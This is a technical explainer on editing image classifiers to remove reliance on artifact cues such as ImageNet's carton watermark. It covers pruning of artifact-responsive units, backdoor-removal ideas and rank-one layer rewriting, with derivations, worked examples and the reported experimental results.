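# Editing classifier rules and pruning artifact-responsive units

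## Artifact cues and the parts of a network that can be changed

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, one of which is "carton", a cardboard box. For more than a decade researchers have used it to train image classifiers, programs that take a picture and output a class name. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, report that 43.8% of the carton training images carry a watermark or a web address. The watermark runs across the middle of the picture in Chinese characters and, according to Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, names a carton factory or someone to contact there. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, found a second mark on the same class, a line of Latin characters in the bottom right corner.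 Classifiers trained on these pictures came to use both marks because they predict the label, even though they have nothing to do with what a box looks like.

A feature like this is an *artifact cue*, which is something in the image that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object. Once someone notices the cue, one possible repair is to change the trained network directly by rewriting one of its layers, silencing the parts that respond to the cue, or running a procedure designed to remove deliberately planted rules.

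The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces misleading correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water, so a classifier can use the background and ignore the bird. Others come from how people collected the pictures, as the carton watermark appears to. Ordinary training does not suppress either kind, because it reinforces any feature that gets the labels right. Much of the literature calls reliance on such correlations "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

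### How much the watermark matters

ImageNet's validation pictures, which are used for testing, include no watermarked cartons. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gets only 48% of the cartons right, compared with 76% across all classes. Li and colleagues laid a half-transparent line of Chinese characters over every validation picture in all 1,000 classes. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Each class has only 50 validation pictures, so that rise amounts to 20 pictures, but the direction is clear. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

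People who download ready-made networks inherit the problem. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) tests the copy of VGG16, an older classifier, that comes with the PyTorch software library. This copy too uses the watermark to predict "carton".

In the ResNet-50 result, the average probability that the model gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points. Most of the new mistakes are therefore probably not pictures mistaken for cartons. Some may occur because the characters cover part of the object. Others may be pictures mistaken for other classes, since Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found in *Mark My Words* that "carton" is not the only class that responds to such watermarks.

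### From pixels to a class name

A picture enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results, called *activations*, are the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and the network then uses them to compute new activations for each picture. A repair can change the weights, or it can leave them alone and rescale the activations.

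In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 or VGG16, most of the weights belong to *filters*. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across its input and produces a map of activations, one for each position, which are high where the local patch matches the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) treats the filter as the basic unit of computation, and its analysis of a scene classifier found units that match recognisable kinds of object. Here, a *unit* is one neuron, or one filter together with its activation map. Bykov and colleagues average the map to get a single number per filter. An *artifact-responsive unit* is one whose activation rises when the artifact cue is present.

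A network need not represent the watermark in a single unit, so researchers also speak of *directions*. Suppose a layer has 512 filters. At each image location it produces 512 activations, which form a vector $a$ in a 512-dimensional space. A direction is a vector $v$ in that space, and the product $v^\top a$ measures how far $a$ lies along it. A single unit is the special case in which $v$ has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else. Anders and colleagues find an artifact's direction by recording activations for pictures with and without the artifact and fitting a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier's weights form $v$.

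A toy case shows why the difference matters. Suppose a watermark raises one unit by 3 and another by 4, a shift of length 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first unit to zero leaves a shift of 4, so most of the watermark's effect survives, and the network loses whatever else that unit contributed. Linhardt and colleagues raise the same difficulty for real networks, where one neuron may support both a valid strategy and a flawed one.

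The last layer uses a separate set of weights for each class to turn activations into a score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Anders and colleagues illustrate how these weights can come to depend on an artifact cue with a two-class example, in which the classes differ only in height on a plot. They shift some points of one class to the right, as a stand-in for the artifact, and train again. The boundary between the classes tilts, even though the classifier still labels every training point correctly. Moving any point to the right then pushes it towards the class that had the artifact.

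*CLIP*, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), works without a fixed list of classes. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors of the same length. Training on 400 million pairs of images and captions brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, the user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a carton", and the class whose text vector lies closest to the image vector wins. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives the measure of closeness between an image $I$ and a text $t$ as

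$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\,\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|},$$

where $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. CLIP thus has no carton weights to correct. A repair inside the image encoder changes the image vector itself, and so it affects every list of classes that anyone uses afterwards.

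CLIP also has the watermark problem. Li and colleagues found that its carton accuracy rises by 12 to 16 points when the watermark is present (six to eight pictures, so the evidence is weaker than for ResNet-50). They also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web-scale collection of captioned images that supplies training data for some CLIP models. A more striking weakness is CLIP's vulnerability to the *typographic attack*, in which someone writes a wrong class name on an object and the model predicts the written word. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues reproduced a well-known case in which a piece of paper reading "iPod" makes the model classify assorted household objects as iPods.

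### Three kinds of direct repair

*Rewriting a mapping* changes what a layer produces when it meets the cue. Santurkar and colleagues treat a layer as a memory that maps a *key*, the vector entering the layer at one image location, to a *value*, the vector the layer produces from it. For a purely linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the edit looks for new weights $W'$ such that

$$W'k^{*}=v^{*},$$

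where $k^{*}$ is the key for the unwanted concept and $v^{*}$ is the value that should replace it. Both come from an *exemplar pair*, two versions of one image that differ only in the concept to be edited. For the carton watermark, one would paste the characters onto a photograph, read off the keys where they sit, and take the values from the same places in the untouched photograph. The method therefore requires a known cue, a mask showing where it is, and at least one pair. It makes no use of class labels. Santurkar and colleagues worked with a single pair in the iPod case: a photograph of a teapot bearing the written note, and the same photograph with the writing masked in white.

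*Pruning* acts on units. Hard pruning, or ablation, sets a unit's output or weights to zero; soft pruning multiplies the output by a factor between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the cue can choose which units to prune by comparing images with and without it. Bykov and colleagues paste watermarks onto pictures, rank units by how well their activations separate the marked pictures from the plain ones, and remove the highest-ranked units. Linhardt and colleagues address the harder case where the user has only clean images and has never seen the cue. They scale each unit by how strongly it responds to those images, so units that barely respond shrink towards zero. This is meant to suppress watermark detectors, but it may also suppress units for legitimate features that the clean images happen not to contain.

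*Backdoor removal* comes from computer security. A *backdoor* is a deliberately planted rule that assigns any image containing a particular pattern, the *trigger*, to a class the attacker chose. Defenders usually do not know the trigger, so many removal procedures start from a small set of clean images and look for the parts of the network that a backdoor would need. One could try the same procedures on a network that has accidentally learned to rely on a watermark.

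Backdoor defences may not transfer to natural artifacts, however, because the two problems differ. An attacker usually stamps the trigger on pictures from many classes and changes their labels, so the trigger is the only thing in those pictures that matches the label. A natural artifact appears in pictures of real cartons, where the carton also matches the label. Anders and colleagues tested how this difference affects detection, using small photographs and a grey patch of three by three pixels. In one training set they put the patch on a quarter of the airplanes. In the other they put it on a tenth of all pictures and relabelled those as airplanes. A standard backdoor detector, which looks for outliers among the activations, scored a perfect 1.0 on the relabelled pictures but barely above 0.5, which is chance, on the patched airplanes. The experiment tested finding the affected training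 pictures, not repairing the network, but it is reason enough not to assume that a good backdoor defence will work on watermarks.

The usual alternative to all three is retraining on altered data. Li and colleagues pasted random watermarks onto training pictures and refitted only the last layer of a ResNet-50, which reduced the accuracy lost to the test watermark from 25.4 points to 5.8. This approach needs labelled images and more training, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that it is not obvious in advance how far its effect will extend, for instance whether it will reach classes missing from the altered data.

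### Clean accuracy, artifact accuracy and the gap between them

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on images without the artifact cue. *Artifact accuracy* is accuracy on images with the cue added, regardless of class. The *artifact gap* is clean accuracy minus artifact accuracy. Linhardt and colleagues explain that marking every test image makes the two test sets identical except for the cue, so any difference in accuracy must come from it. Even an ideal classifier may show a small gap, because a pasted mark can hide part of the object.

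The gap is a poor guide when taken alone. Here is an invented example with two repairs of the same classifier.

| | Clean accuracy | Artifact accuracy | Artifact gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Repair A | 79% | 75% | 4 points |
| Repair B | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Repair B has the smaller gap but is worse than Repair A. With Repair B, the classifier gets no more of the marked pictures right than before, and it does as badly on clean ones. Repair A loses one point of accuracy on clean pictures and gains fifteen on marked ones.

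Something close to Repair B happens in practice. When Linhardt and colleagues increased the strength of their pruning, the gap between clean and artifact accuracy on most datasets shrank to a minimum or stayed there for a while. Both accuracies then fell together as the pruning removed useful features too. A user who has never seen the cue cannot measure artifact accuracy and has to set the strength by watching clean accuracy. As a rule of thumb, Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a 1% to 5% loss of accuracy on the clean images available.

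### Targeting and reach

Two things remain to check after all three figures are reported. One is *targeting*, or whether the repair changes anything besides the response to the cue. Clean accuracy reveals large damage, but on ImageNet it averages over 1,000 classes, so a repair could ruin one class completely and lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. It is more informative to check the images where harm is likely. After an edit that made the network treat snowy roads as ordinary roads, Santurkar and colleagues checked the ImageNet pictures that contain snow, including classes such as "ski" in which snow belongs. For a watermark repair, the equivalent would be to check classes like "book jacket", in which writing is a legitimate clue.

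A repair can also shift the network's reliance from one cue to another. Li and colleagues built composite pictures in which both the background and a second object predict the type of car. One standard training method, given labels for the background only, cut the accuracy lost to an unusual background from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the loss from an unusual second object grew from 11.3 points to 26.9. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which studies retraining on edited images, treats this as the normal situation, because real data contain several such cues and any set of edits covers only some of them. Neither work tested weight edits like those described above, but there is no obvious reason why such edits would avoid this problem.

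The other check is whether the repair works beyond the images used to make it, starting with images from other classes. A watermark edit made with a photograph of a teapot is of little use if it works only on teapots, so Santurkar and colleagues take their exemplar pairs from one class and test on the rest.

The effect also depends on the watermark's text. Li and colleagues changed the text and retested ResNet-50. The original characters, a Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, lowered overall accuracy by 26.6 points and raised accuracy on cartons by 40. The Chinese numerals from one to six lowered overall accuracy by 6.1 points and raised carton accuracy by 22, while the English word "shortcut" lowered the first by 6.4 and raised the second by 8. Li and colleagues suspect that the intricate characters do the most damage because they look most like the marks in the training set.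 A tester who used English text would therefore find a small gap before any repair, and could easily credit the repair for the gap being small.

The last part of an edit's reach is the range of image conditions in which it works. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the images used to build or edit a model and those it is later given, such as a change of camera, lighting, weather or artistic style. Santurkar and colleagues test a mild version of this. After editing a network to accept wooden wheels as wheels, they test it on both the wood texture from the exemplars and textures not used in the edit.

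## How a layer is rewritten so that one concept produces another output

Infinitely many weight matrices $W'$ satisfy the condition $W'k^{*}=v^{*}$. A layer that maps 512 numbers to another 512 has 262,144 weights, and the condition fixes only 512 weighted sums of them. Most of these matrices would ruin the classifier, so the method must pick one that preserves the layer's other behaviour.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed a method for rewriting a layer of a generator, a network that produces pictures instead of classifying them. They wanted to change a single rule while keeping everything else the same, for instance to stop the generator from drawing watermarks it had learned from its training photographs. Santurkar and colleagues then adapted the method to classifiers.

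### A layer as a memory

The starting point is an idea from the early 1970s, that a matrix can store pairs of vectors. Take keys $k_1, k_2, \ldots$ of length one, all at right angles to each other, and build the matrix

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

Multiplying $W$ by $k_j$ gives back exactly $v_j$, because $k_i^{\top}k_j$ is zero for every other key. A layer with 512 inputs has room for only 512 keys at right angles, however, and a trained network meets far more kinds of image patch than that. Its keys overlap, so the best a matrix can do is to keep the total error small:

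$$W=\arg\min_{W}\sum_i\|v_i-Wk_i\|^2 .$$

Classifiers aren't trained this way, so the memory view needs some defence. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem that gives it partial support. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adds the product of an input vector and an error signal to a linear layer's weights, so the finished weights are the starting weights plus a long sum of stored pairs. But the stored values are corrections, not the outputs one wants to recall, so this is not quite the memory that Bau and colleagues assume. A simpler defence is that the derivation below works for any values that $W$ already fits as well as possible. If we take the values to be the layer's current outputs, the fit is perfect, and preserving the memory means keeping those outputs for every key except the one being edited.

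In a convolutional layer, a key comes from a single location, but a filter usually spans three by three locations, so one key contributes to nine places in the output. Bau and colleagues therefore enlarge the value to cover all nine. In a layer that goes from 512 channels to 256, the key has 512 numbers and the value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304. Rearranging the weights into a 2,304 by 512 matrix doesn't change the computation.

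### Keys and values from an exemplar pair

The keys and values come from a pair of exemplar images, each passed through the network once. Let $x$ be the original photograph of a box and $\tilde{x}$ the copy with the watermark. The keys $k^{*}$ are the activations for $\tilde{x}$ just before the chosen layer, and the values $v^{*}$ are the activations for $x$ just after it, at the same spatial locations.

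The mask showing where the watermark sits has the resolution of the photograph, but the layer works on a coarser grid, so the mask must be shrunk to that grid to mark the same places. VGG16 normally takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layers work on a 14 by 14 grid, so each location stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A watermark strip 32 pixels high and as wide as the picture becomes two rows of 14 locations, if the strip lines up with the blocks. This set of locations is $S$, and a single exemplar pair then supplies 28 keys and 28 values.

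The method does not need class labels because the layers after the edited one stay unchanged. If the edited layer gives the same output for $\tilde{x}$ as the old layer gave for $x$, then every later activation is the same too, and so is the prediction. The edit therefore also copies the network's mistakes. If the classifier mistook the plain box for a crate, a perfect edit makes it mistake the watermarked box for a crate as well.

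Matching the layer's outputs also avoids teaching the network to treat the written word "iPod" as a sign of teapots. That could happen if someone instead trained the network on the altered picture, which shows a teapot with the iPod note, using the label "teapot".

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of edit to backdoors and artifact cues. They point out that another advantage of this setting is that the network already produces the wanted activations whenever the cue is absent. The edit only has to map the cue to an existing response, which should be easier than teaching the layer something new.

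### The constrained problem

Santurkar and colleagues look for the new weights by solving

$$\min_{\Lambda}\;\sum_{s\in S}\big\|f(k^{*}_{s};W')-v^{*}_{s}\big\|\qquad\text{under the constraint}\qquad W'-W=\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}.$$

Here $s$ is a location in $S$, and $f(k;W')$ is the layer's output for key $k$ under the new weights. The sum measures how far the layer's outputs are from the target values. The constraint limits how the weights may change, and it has three parts.

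The vector $d$ stands for the concept. It is the top eigenvector of the keys in $S$, meaning the single direction that accounts for as much of their combined squared length as possible. With only one key, $d$ points along that key. (Bau and colleagues write $d$ for the whole product $C^{-1}k^{*}$, which can confuse anyone reading the two papers side by side. With several keys they also rescale the keys by $C^{-1/2}$ before looking for the top direction.)

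The matrix $C=\sum_k kk^{\top}$ summarises the keys that the layer receives from ordinary images. Its diagonal entries record how strongly each input channel tends to be active, and the others record which channels are active together. Santurkar and colleagues compute it from the test images, without labels. They do not subtract the average, as they would for a covariance matrix, because a channel that is always 5 has no variance, yet any change to its weight shifts the output on every image. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, report that their version of the method subtracted the average by mistake. They suspect that this made little difference, because nearby normalisation layers keep the averages small.

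The only unknown is the vector $\Lambda$, which has one number for each output of the layer. Each number sets how far that output moves and whether it moves up or down. Since $\Lambda$ and $C^{-1}d$ are both vectors, their outer product is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row. This makes the change a *rank-one update*, which alters the layer's response along a single input direction.

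### Deriving the update for a linear layer

The odd-looking factor $C^{-1}$ follows from the memory view. Assume that the layer is purely linear and that there is one key $k^{*}$ with one wanted value $v^{*}$. Put all the ordinary keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, so that $C=KK^{\top}$. The new weights should do as well as possible on the old pairs while storing the new pair exactly:

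$$\min_{W'}\|V-W'K\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k^{*}=v^{*}.$$

The standard tool for a minimum under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown for each condition. Calling these multipliers $\Lambda$ (up to a constant factor) and setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

$$W'KK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k^{*\top}.$$

The old weights solve the same problem without the constraint, so they satisfy $WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $V$:

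$$(W'-W)\,C=\Lambda k^{*\top},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^{*})^{\top}.$$

The rank-one form is thus a consequence of the problem and not an extra assumption. To find $\Lambda$, multiply both sides by $k^{*}$ and use $W'k^{*}=v^{*}$. This gives $v^{*}-Wk^{*}=\Lambda\,(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^{*})$, where the bracket is an ordinary number, and so

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^{*}-Wk^{*})\,(C^{-1}k^{*})^{\top}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^{*}}.$$

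In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues use this closed-form solution to change individual facts in language models. It applies directly because the relevant layers are linear enough.

The formula also tells us what the edit does to any other input. For a key $k$, the output changes by

$$W'k-Wk=\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^{*}}\,(v^{*}-Wk^{*}).$$

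Every input receives the same correction, scaled by a single number that depends on the input. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues use that number to measure how much of an edit reaches another key (*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, 2026). It is 1 for $k^{*}$. For a good repair, it should be near 1 for the same watermark on other pictures and near 0 for everything else.

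### A worked example

In an invented example, a layer has two inputs and one output. The first input increases when a patch shows a box shape, the second when it shows overlaid text, and later layers use the output as evidence for "carton". The weights are $W=(0.2,\,2.0)$, so text has ten times the weight of shape. The key for a watermarked patch is $k^{*}=(0.6,\,0.8)$, where the shape entry is nonzero because the watermark lies over a box. The desired output for this key is 0.

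In ordinary images the shape input is often strong and the text input rarely is, which gives $C=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$. These are mean squares; using totals instead would make no difference, because a constant factor in $C$ cancels out of the formula. The calculation runs as follows:

$$Wk^{*}=0.2\times0.6+2.0\times0.8=1.72$$

$$C^{-1}k^{*}=\left(\tfrac{0.6}{4},\,\tfrac{0.8}{0.25}\right)=(0.15,\,3.2)$$

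$$k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^{*}=0.6\times0.15+0.8\times3.2=2.65$$

$$W'=(0.2,\,2.0)-\tfrac{1.72}{2.65}\,(0.15,\,3.2)\approx(0.103,\,-0.077)$$

Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix amounts to assuming that both inputs are equally common. The denominator becomes $0.36+0.64=1$, and the new weights are $(0.2,\,2.0)-1.72\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(-0.832,\,0.624)$. Both edits meet the condition exactly, but they produce different outputs for other inputs.

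| Input (shape, text) | Old output | Edited, using $C$ | Edited, using the identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarked patch (0.6, 0.8) | 1.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary shape (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.103 | −0.832 |
| Text alone (0, 1) | 2.0 | −0.077 | 0.624 |

The identity edit removes the watermark's effect largely by making the shape of a box count against "carton". It changes the output for an ordinary shape by 1.032. With $C$, the change is 0.097, less than a tenth as much but still about half of the small original output. The shape input receives 0.6 of the correction with the identity edit and about 0.057 with $C$.

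$C^{-1}$ changes which inputs count as similar. The watermark key and the plain shape are originally 53 degrees apart. Dividing their shape and text components by those components' typical sizes (2 and 0.5) gives (0.3, 1.6) and (0.5, 0), which are 79 degrees apart. An edit aimed at the watermark key therefore barely affects the plain shape.

$C$ therefore protects the layer's average behaviour on the sampled images. In the example, the mean squared change in output over ordinary images is 1.12 with $C$, the lowest possible for weights that meet the condition, and 4.73 with the identity. But nearly all of the change with $C$ comes from the text input. $C$ protects common directions by moving the change into rare ones, regardless of whether those rare directions matter.

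How much this protection helps in practice depends on the layer. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used the identity version on the last layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes to delete one class, with little effect on the other nine. Classes that distinct may already have nearly orthogonal keys, in which case $C$ makes little difference.

The choice of sample matters too. If it contains no text, the text entry of $C$ is zero and $C^{-1}$ does not exist; the usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal. As the text entry in the example shrinks towards zero, the edited weights approach (0.2, −0.15), which leave the response to shape unchanged. This suggests that the edit does not harm responses to the sampled keys, although Yang and colleagues argue that a key lying partly outside the sample in this way leads to an edit that damages what the layer had already learned. The danger is to inputs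 missing from the sample. If the images used to compute $C$ included no book covers, nothing would prevent the edit from changing how the layer responds to their titles.

### Why real layers need optimisation

In a classifier, multiplying by $W$ is only one step between key and value. Santurkar and colleagues treat the convolution, batch normalisation (which rescales each channel) and a rectifier (which replaces negative numbers with zero) as one layer. The closed form no longer applies. If a rectifier followed the output in the worked example, any weights that gave the watermarked patch zero or less would meet the target, so the equation would no longer determine a single $\Lambda$.

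The number of keys is a second obstacle. Each of the 28 locations has its own target value, but a rank-one update applies the same correction at every location, varying only in strength, so it cannot match all the targets. With filters three locations wide, the contributions of neighbouring keys also add up in the output.

The remedy is to keep the direction from the linear derivation and search for $\Lambda$ numerically. The program starts from the old weights, computes the layer's outputs for the altered image, measures their distance from the target values, and adjusts $\Lambda$ by gradient descent to reduce that distance. $W$, $C$ and $d$ stay fixed. Bau and colleagues also use a variant that adjusts all the layer's weights freely and, every ten steps, projects the accumulated change back onto the allowed direction.

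To test how much the restriction to one direction contributes, they edited a face generator to produce more smiles. On a scale of perceptual difference where 0 means no change, the rest of the face changed by 0.04 with projection, 0.14 when they searched for $\Lambda$ directly, and 0.30 when they changed the same layer without restricting the direction. So the restriction helps even where the algebra behind it holds only roughly. Why it helps is less certain, since Brown and colleagues found that much of the benefit in classifiers comes from limiting the rank, with or without $C$.

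ResNets complicate editing because their layers are grouped into blocks, and a skip connection adds each block's input to the output of its layers. Some of the watermark's signal therefore bypasses any layer edited within the block. Brown and colleagues, following Santurkar and colleagues, edit only the last convolution of a block, which is the last place where a correction can offset the signal the skip connection adds.

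### Matching the whole image

The mask marks the part of the picture to change. Santurkar and colleagues found that the edit worked better when they ignored the mask and required matching outputs at every location.

There are two likely reasons. First, activations at one location in a deep layer depend on a wide area of the original pixels, so a watermark also alters keys well outside the shrunken mask, and a masked edit leaves those uncorrected. Second, the two pictures have nearly the same keys far from the watermark, so requiring the old outputs there discourages changes to how the layer handles ordinary content. This requirement applies to the real, nonlinear layer, whereas $C$ protects ordinary content only through the linear approximation.

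This somewhat weakens a criticism in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025), that earlier editing methods often depend on object masks. Yang and colleagues likewise edit whole images to avoid drawing masks. Someone still has to produce the matching pair, which takes a few lines of code for watermarks but can take manual work for other artifacts. Some of the skin-lesion photographs in their study show coloured patches beside the lesions, and Yang and colleagues had to cover each patch by hand with skin copied from elsewhere in the picture.

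### Assumptions that can fail

A rank-one edit assumes that one direction carries the concept, but some of Bau and colleagues' edits needed more. Removing glasses from generated faces took three directions and still left some of the side pieces. Thinning out the trees in front of churches took ten directions. Text could easily be as varied, since Li and colleagues found that a watermark's effect changed so much with its characters.

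Verma and colleagues edited facts in language models in English and computed how much of each edit reached the keys for the same facts in other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. Two versions of a concept that look equivalent to a person can thus lie in quite different directions inside a network. Whether Chinese and Latin watermarks do so in an image classifier is a separate question, which one could answer by pasting both onto the same photographs and computing the same ratio from their keys before making any edit.

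The method also assumes that the user has picked the right layer. In an early layer, the keys represent strokes and edges, which watermarks share with fences and window frames. In a late layer, a single key may mix the watermark with the object under it. Bau and colleagues looked for layers whose locations are fairly independent of each other. They rendered small patches of activations on their own and compared the results with crops from complete images. In one of their generators, this test favoured layers six to eleven. A classifier doesn't generate images, so the test can't be applied to it directly.

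Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time, and the results varied widely, with no layer best in every case. They therefore score each layer by how much of the difference between the two predictions passes through it along the direction that the edit would change. They edit the layer with the highest score, then score the layers again. The score is a first-order estimate, valid only for small changes to the weights, and an edit strong enough to remove a watermark's influence may not be small. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) trains a procedure to choose which part of the model to edit.

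The edit assumes that no correct prediction needs the concept, and this is the assumption most likely to cause harm unnoticed. In the worked example, the edit lowered the output for text alone from 2.0 to −0.077. That is the intended result if the text is a watermark, but it creates a new fault if the text is the title on a book jacket. $C$ does little to prevent this, because book jackets are one class in a thousand and barely affect an average over ordinary images. The edit therefore treats the direction they depend on as one it can change with little effect on other images. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they tested edits on artificially altered pictures, they manually excluded the classes that even a person could not recognise once the concept had changed.

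## What rewriting repaired in experiments

Santurkar and colleagues published the first results for classifiers in 2021. They tested rewriting on vehicles in snow, on objects with the word "iPod" on them, and on a much larger set of artificially restyled photographs. Each time, they compared it with *fine-tuning*, which continues ordinary training on the same exemplars. Local fine-tuning adjusts one layer, and global fine-tuning adjusts that layer and every layer after it. Unlike rewriting, both need class labels.

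### Vehicles on snowy roads

For the snow test, Santurkar and colleagues started with a VGG16 trained on ImageNet and a single picture of a police van. They marked the road by hand and covered it with snow texture taken from a photograph. The edit changed only the last convolutional layer.

The test pictures were real photographs from seven classes other than "police van", the class that supplied the exemplar. These included fire trucks, school buses and traffic lights. Each class had about 20 photographs, except traffic lights, for which the search found only nine. The edit reduced errors in several of these classes, so its effect extended beyond the exemplar's class. Neither kind of fine-tuning helped. The size of the gain in any one class is less certain, because with 20 photographs, a single one changes the error rate by five percentage points.

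The edit could have hurt accuracy on pictures in which snow is a legitimate clue. Among ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, a segmentation model (a network that labels each region of an image) found 246 containing snow. The classifier's accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three pictures, which could easily be chance. But this is a fairly easy test, because the classifier gets only 73.7% of all ImageNet test pictures right, so the snow pictures, where it started at 92%, probably include few borderline cases.

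### The word "iPod"

A written label is much more like a watermark than snow, which is a natural change of scene. To test labels, Santurkar and colleagues used the version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They photographed each of six household objects (a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet tissue, a vase and a wine bottle) plain, with a handwritten "iPod" note attached, and with a blank piece of paper attached. The blank paper did not fool the model, so the writing caused the errors.

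The edit mapped "iPod" to a blank area and corrected every error caused by the notes, both with the teapot exemplar described earlier and with an ImageNet picture of a can opener with "iPod" typed across it. The can opener result is more convincing because, unlike the teapot, the can opener was not one of the six test objects, and the edit had to carry over from typed letters to handwriting.

Global fine-tuning also fixed most of the errors, but only with carefully chosen settings, and it caused new errors. When the exemplar was the teapot, the model began to misclassify other pictures as teapots and became much worse at recognising ordinary pictures of iPods. Local fine-tuning fixed only some of the errors. The rewritten model kept nearly all its accuracy on clean pictures.

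"Every error" here covers only six objects and one word. Even if we treat the objects as six independent trials, six successes out of six are compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true failure rate as high as 39%. The plain backgrounds also made the test easier. More importantly, the experiment did not include a second word, and "taxi" or "pizza" may not lie along the one direction that the edit changed. The result therefore shows that one image can be enough to stop one known word from causing errors, but not that the model stopped responding to text in general.

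### Thousands of restyled photographs

Santurkar and colleagues built an automatic pipeline to test more cases than they could photograph. A segmentation model finds a concept, such as "road" or "wheel", in existing test pictures. A style-transfer model, which repaints a region in the texture of another image, then makes the road snowy or the wheel wooden. They used eight styles, including graffiti, gravel and autumn colours, with three sample textures for each.

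They kept only concepts that mattered to the classifier. Restyling the concept had to lower accuracy by at least 15% in three or more classes, and the concept had to appear in at least a fifth of each class's test pictures. They tested a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 trained on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs.

Each edit used three or ten exemplar pairs from a single class. The measure of success was

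$$\%\text{ errors corrected}=100\times\frac{N_{\text{pre}}(D)-N_{\text{post}}(D)}{N_{\text{pre}}(D)},$$

where $D$ is the set of pictures that the original network classified correctly before restyling. $N_{\text{pre}}(D)$ and $N_{\text{post}}(D)$ are the numbers it gets wrong after restyling, before and after the edit. A perfect repair scores 100%. The score is negative if the edit causes more errors than it fixes.

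If a network originally classifies 200 pictures correctly and restyling makes it miss 60 of them, its accuracy on the restyled pictures is 70%. An edit that reduces the misses to 45 corrects 25% of the errors and raises accuracy to 77.5%. The percentage of errors corrected is a net figure, so an edit that fixes 15 errors scores the same as one that fixes 25 but introduces ten new ones.

Rewriting often corrected more than 20% of the errors in classes that had supplied no exemplars, even with only three pairs. It also worked on textures it had not seen, such as a different kind of wood. In a typical case, though, most of the errors remained. Fine-tuning did much worse. It corrected errors in the class that supplied the exemplars but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others. Giving it more exemplars or allowing a larger loss of overall accuracy often made the results in those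 other classes even worse.

The comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning, which received a handful of pictures that all had the same label. An easy way to fit them is to raise that label's score, and someone with labelled pictures from many classes would not train this way. However, Santurkar and colleagues also tested a version of rewriting without the rank-one limit. It used the same layer and target outputs, again with no labels, and corrected significantly fewer errors both in the exemplar class and elsewhere. The advantage of rewriting therefore doesn't come only from avoiding labels. Limiting the change to one direction also seems to stop the layer from fitting the few exemplars too closely.

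Using more exemplars improved the results of rewriting in all classes, but improved those of fine-tuning only in the class the exemplars came from. Rewriting also worked better in later layers, at least in the VGG16 examined most closely.

### How much data a one-image edit uses

Santurkar and colleagues describe their method as needing essentially no additional data, which is true of calculating the new weights, but the method also requires choosing which layer to edit, the step size and the number of steps. For VGG16, they tried four layers and five combinations of step size and step count.

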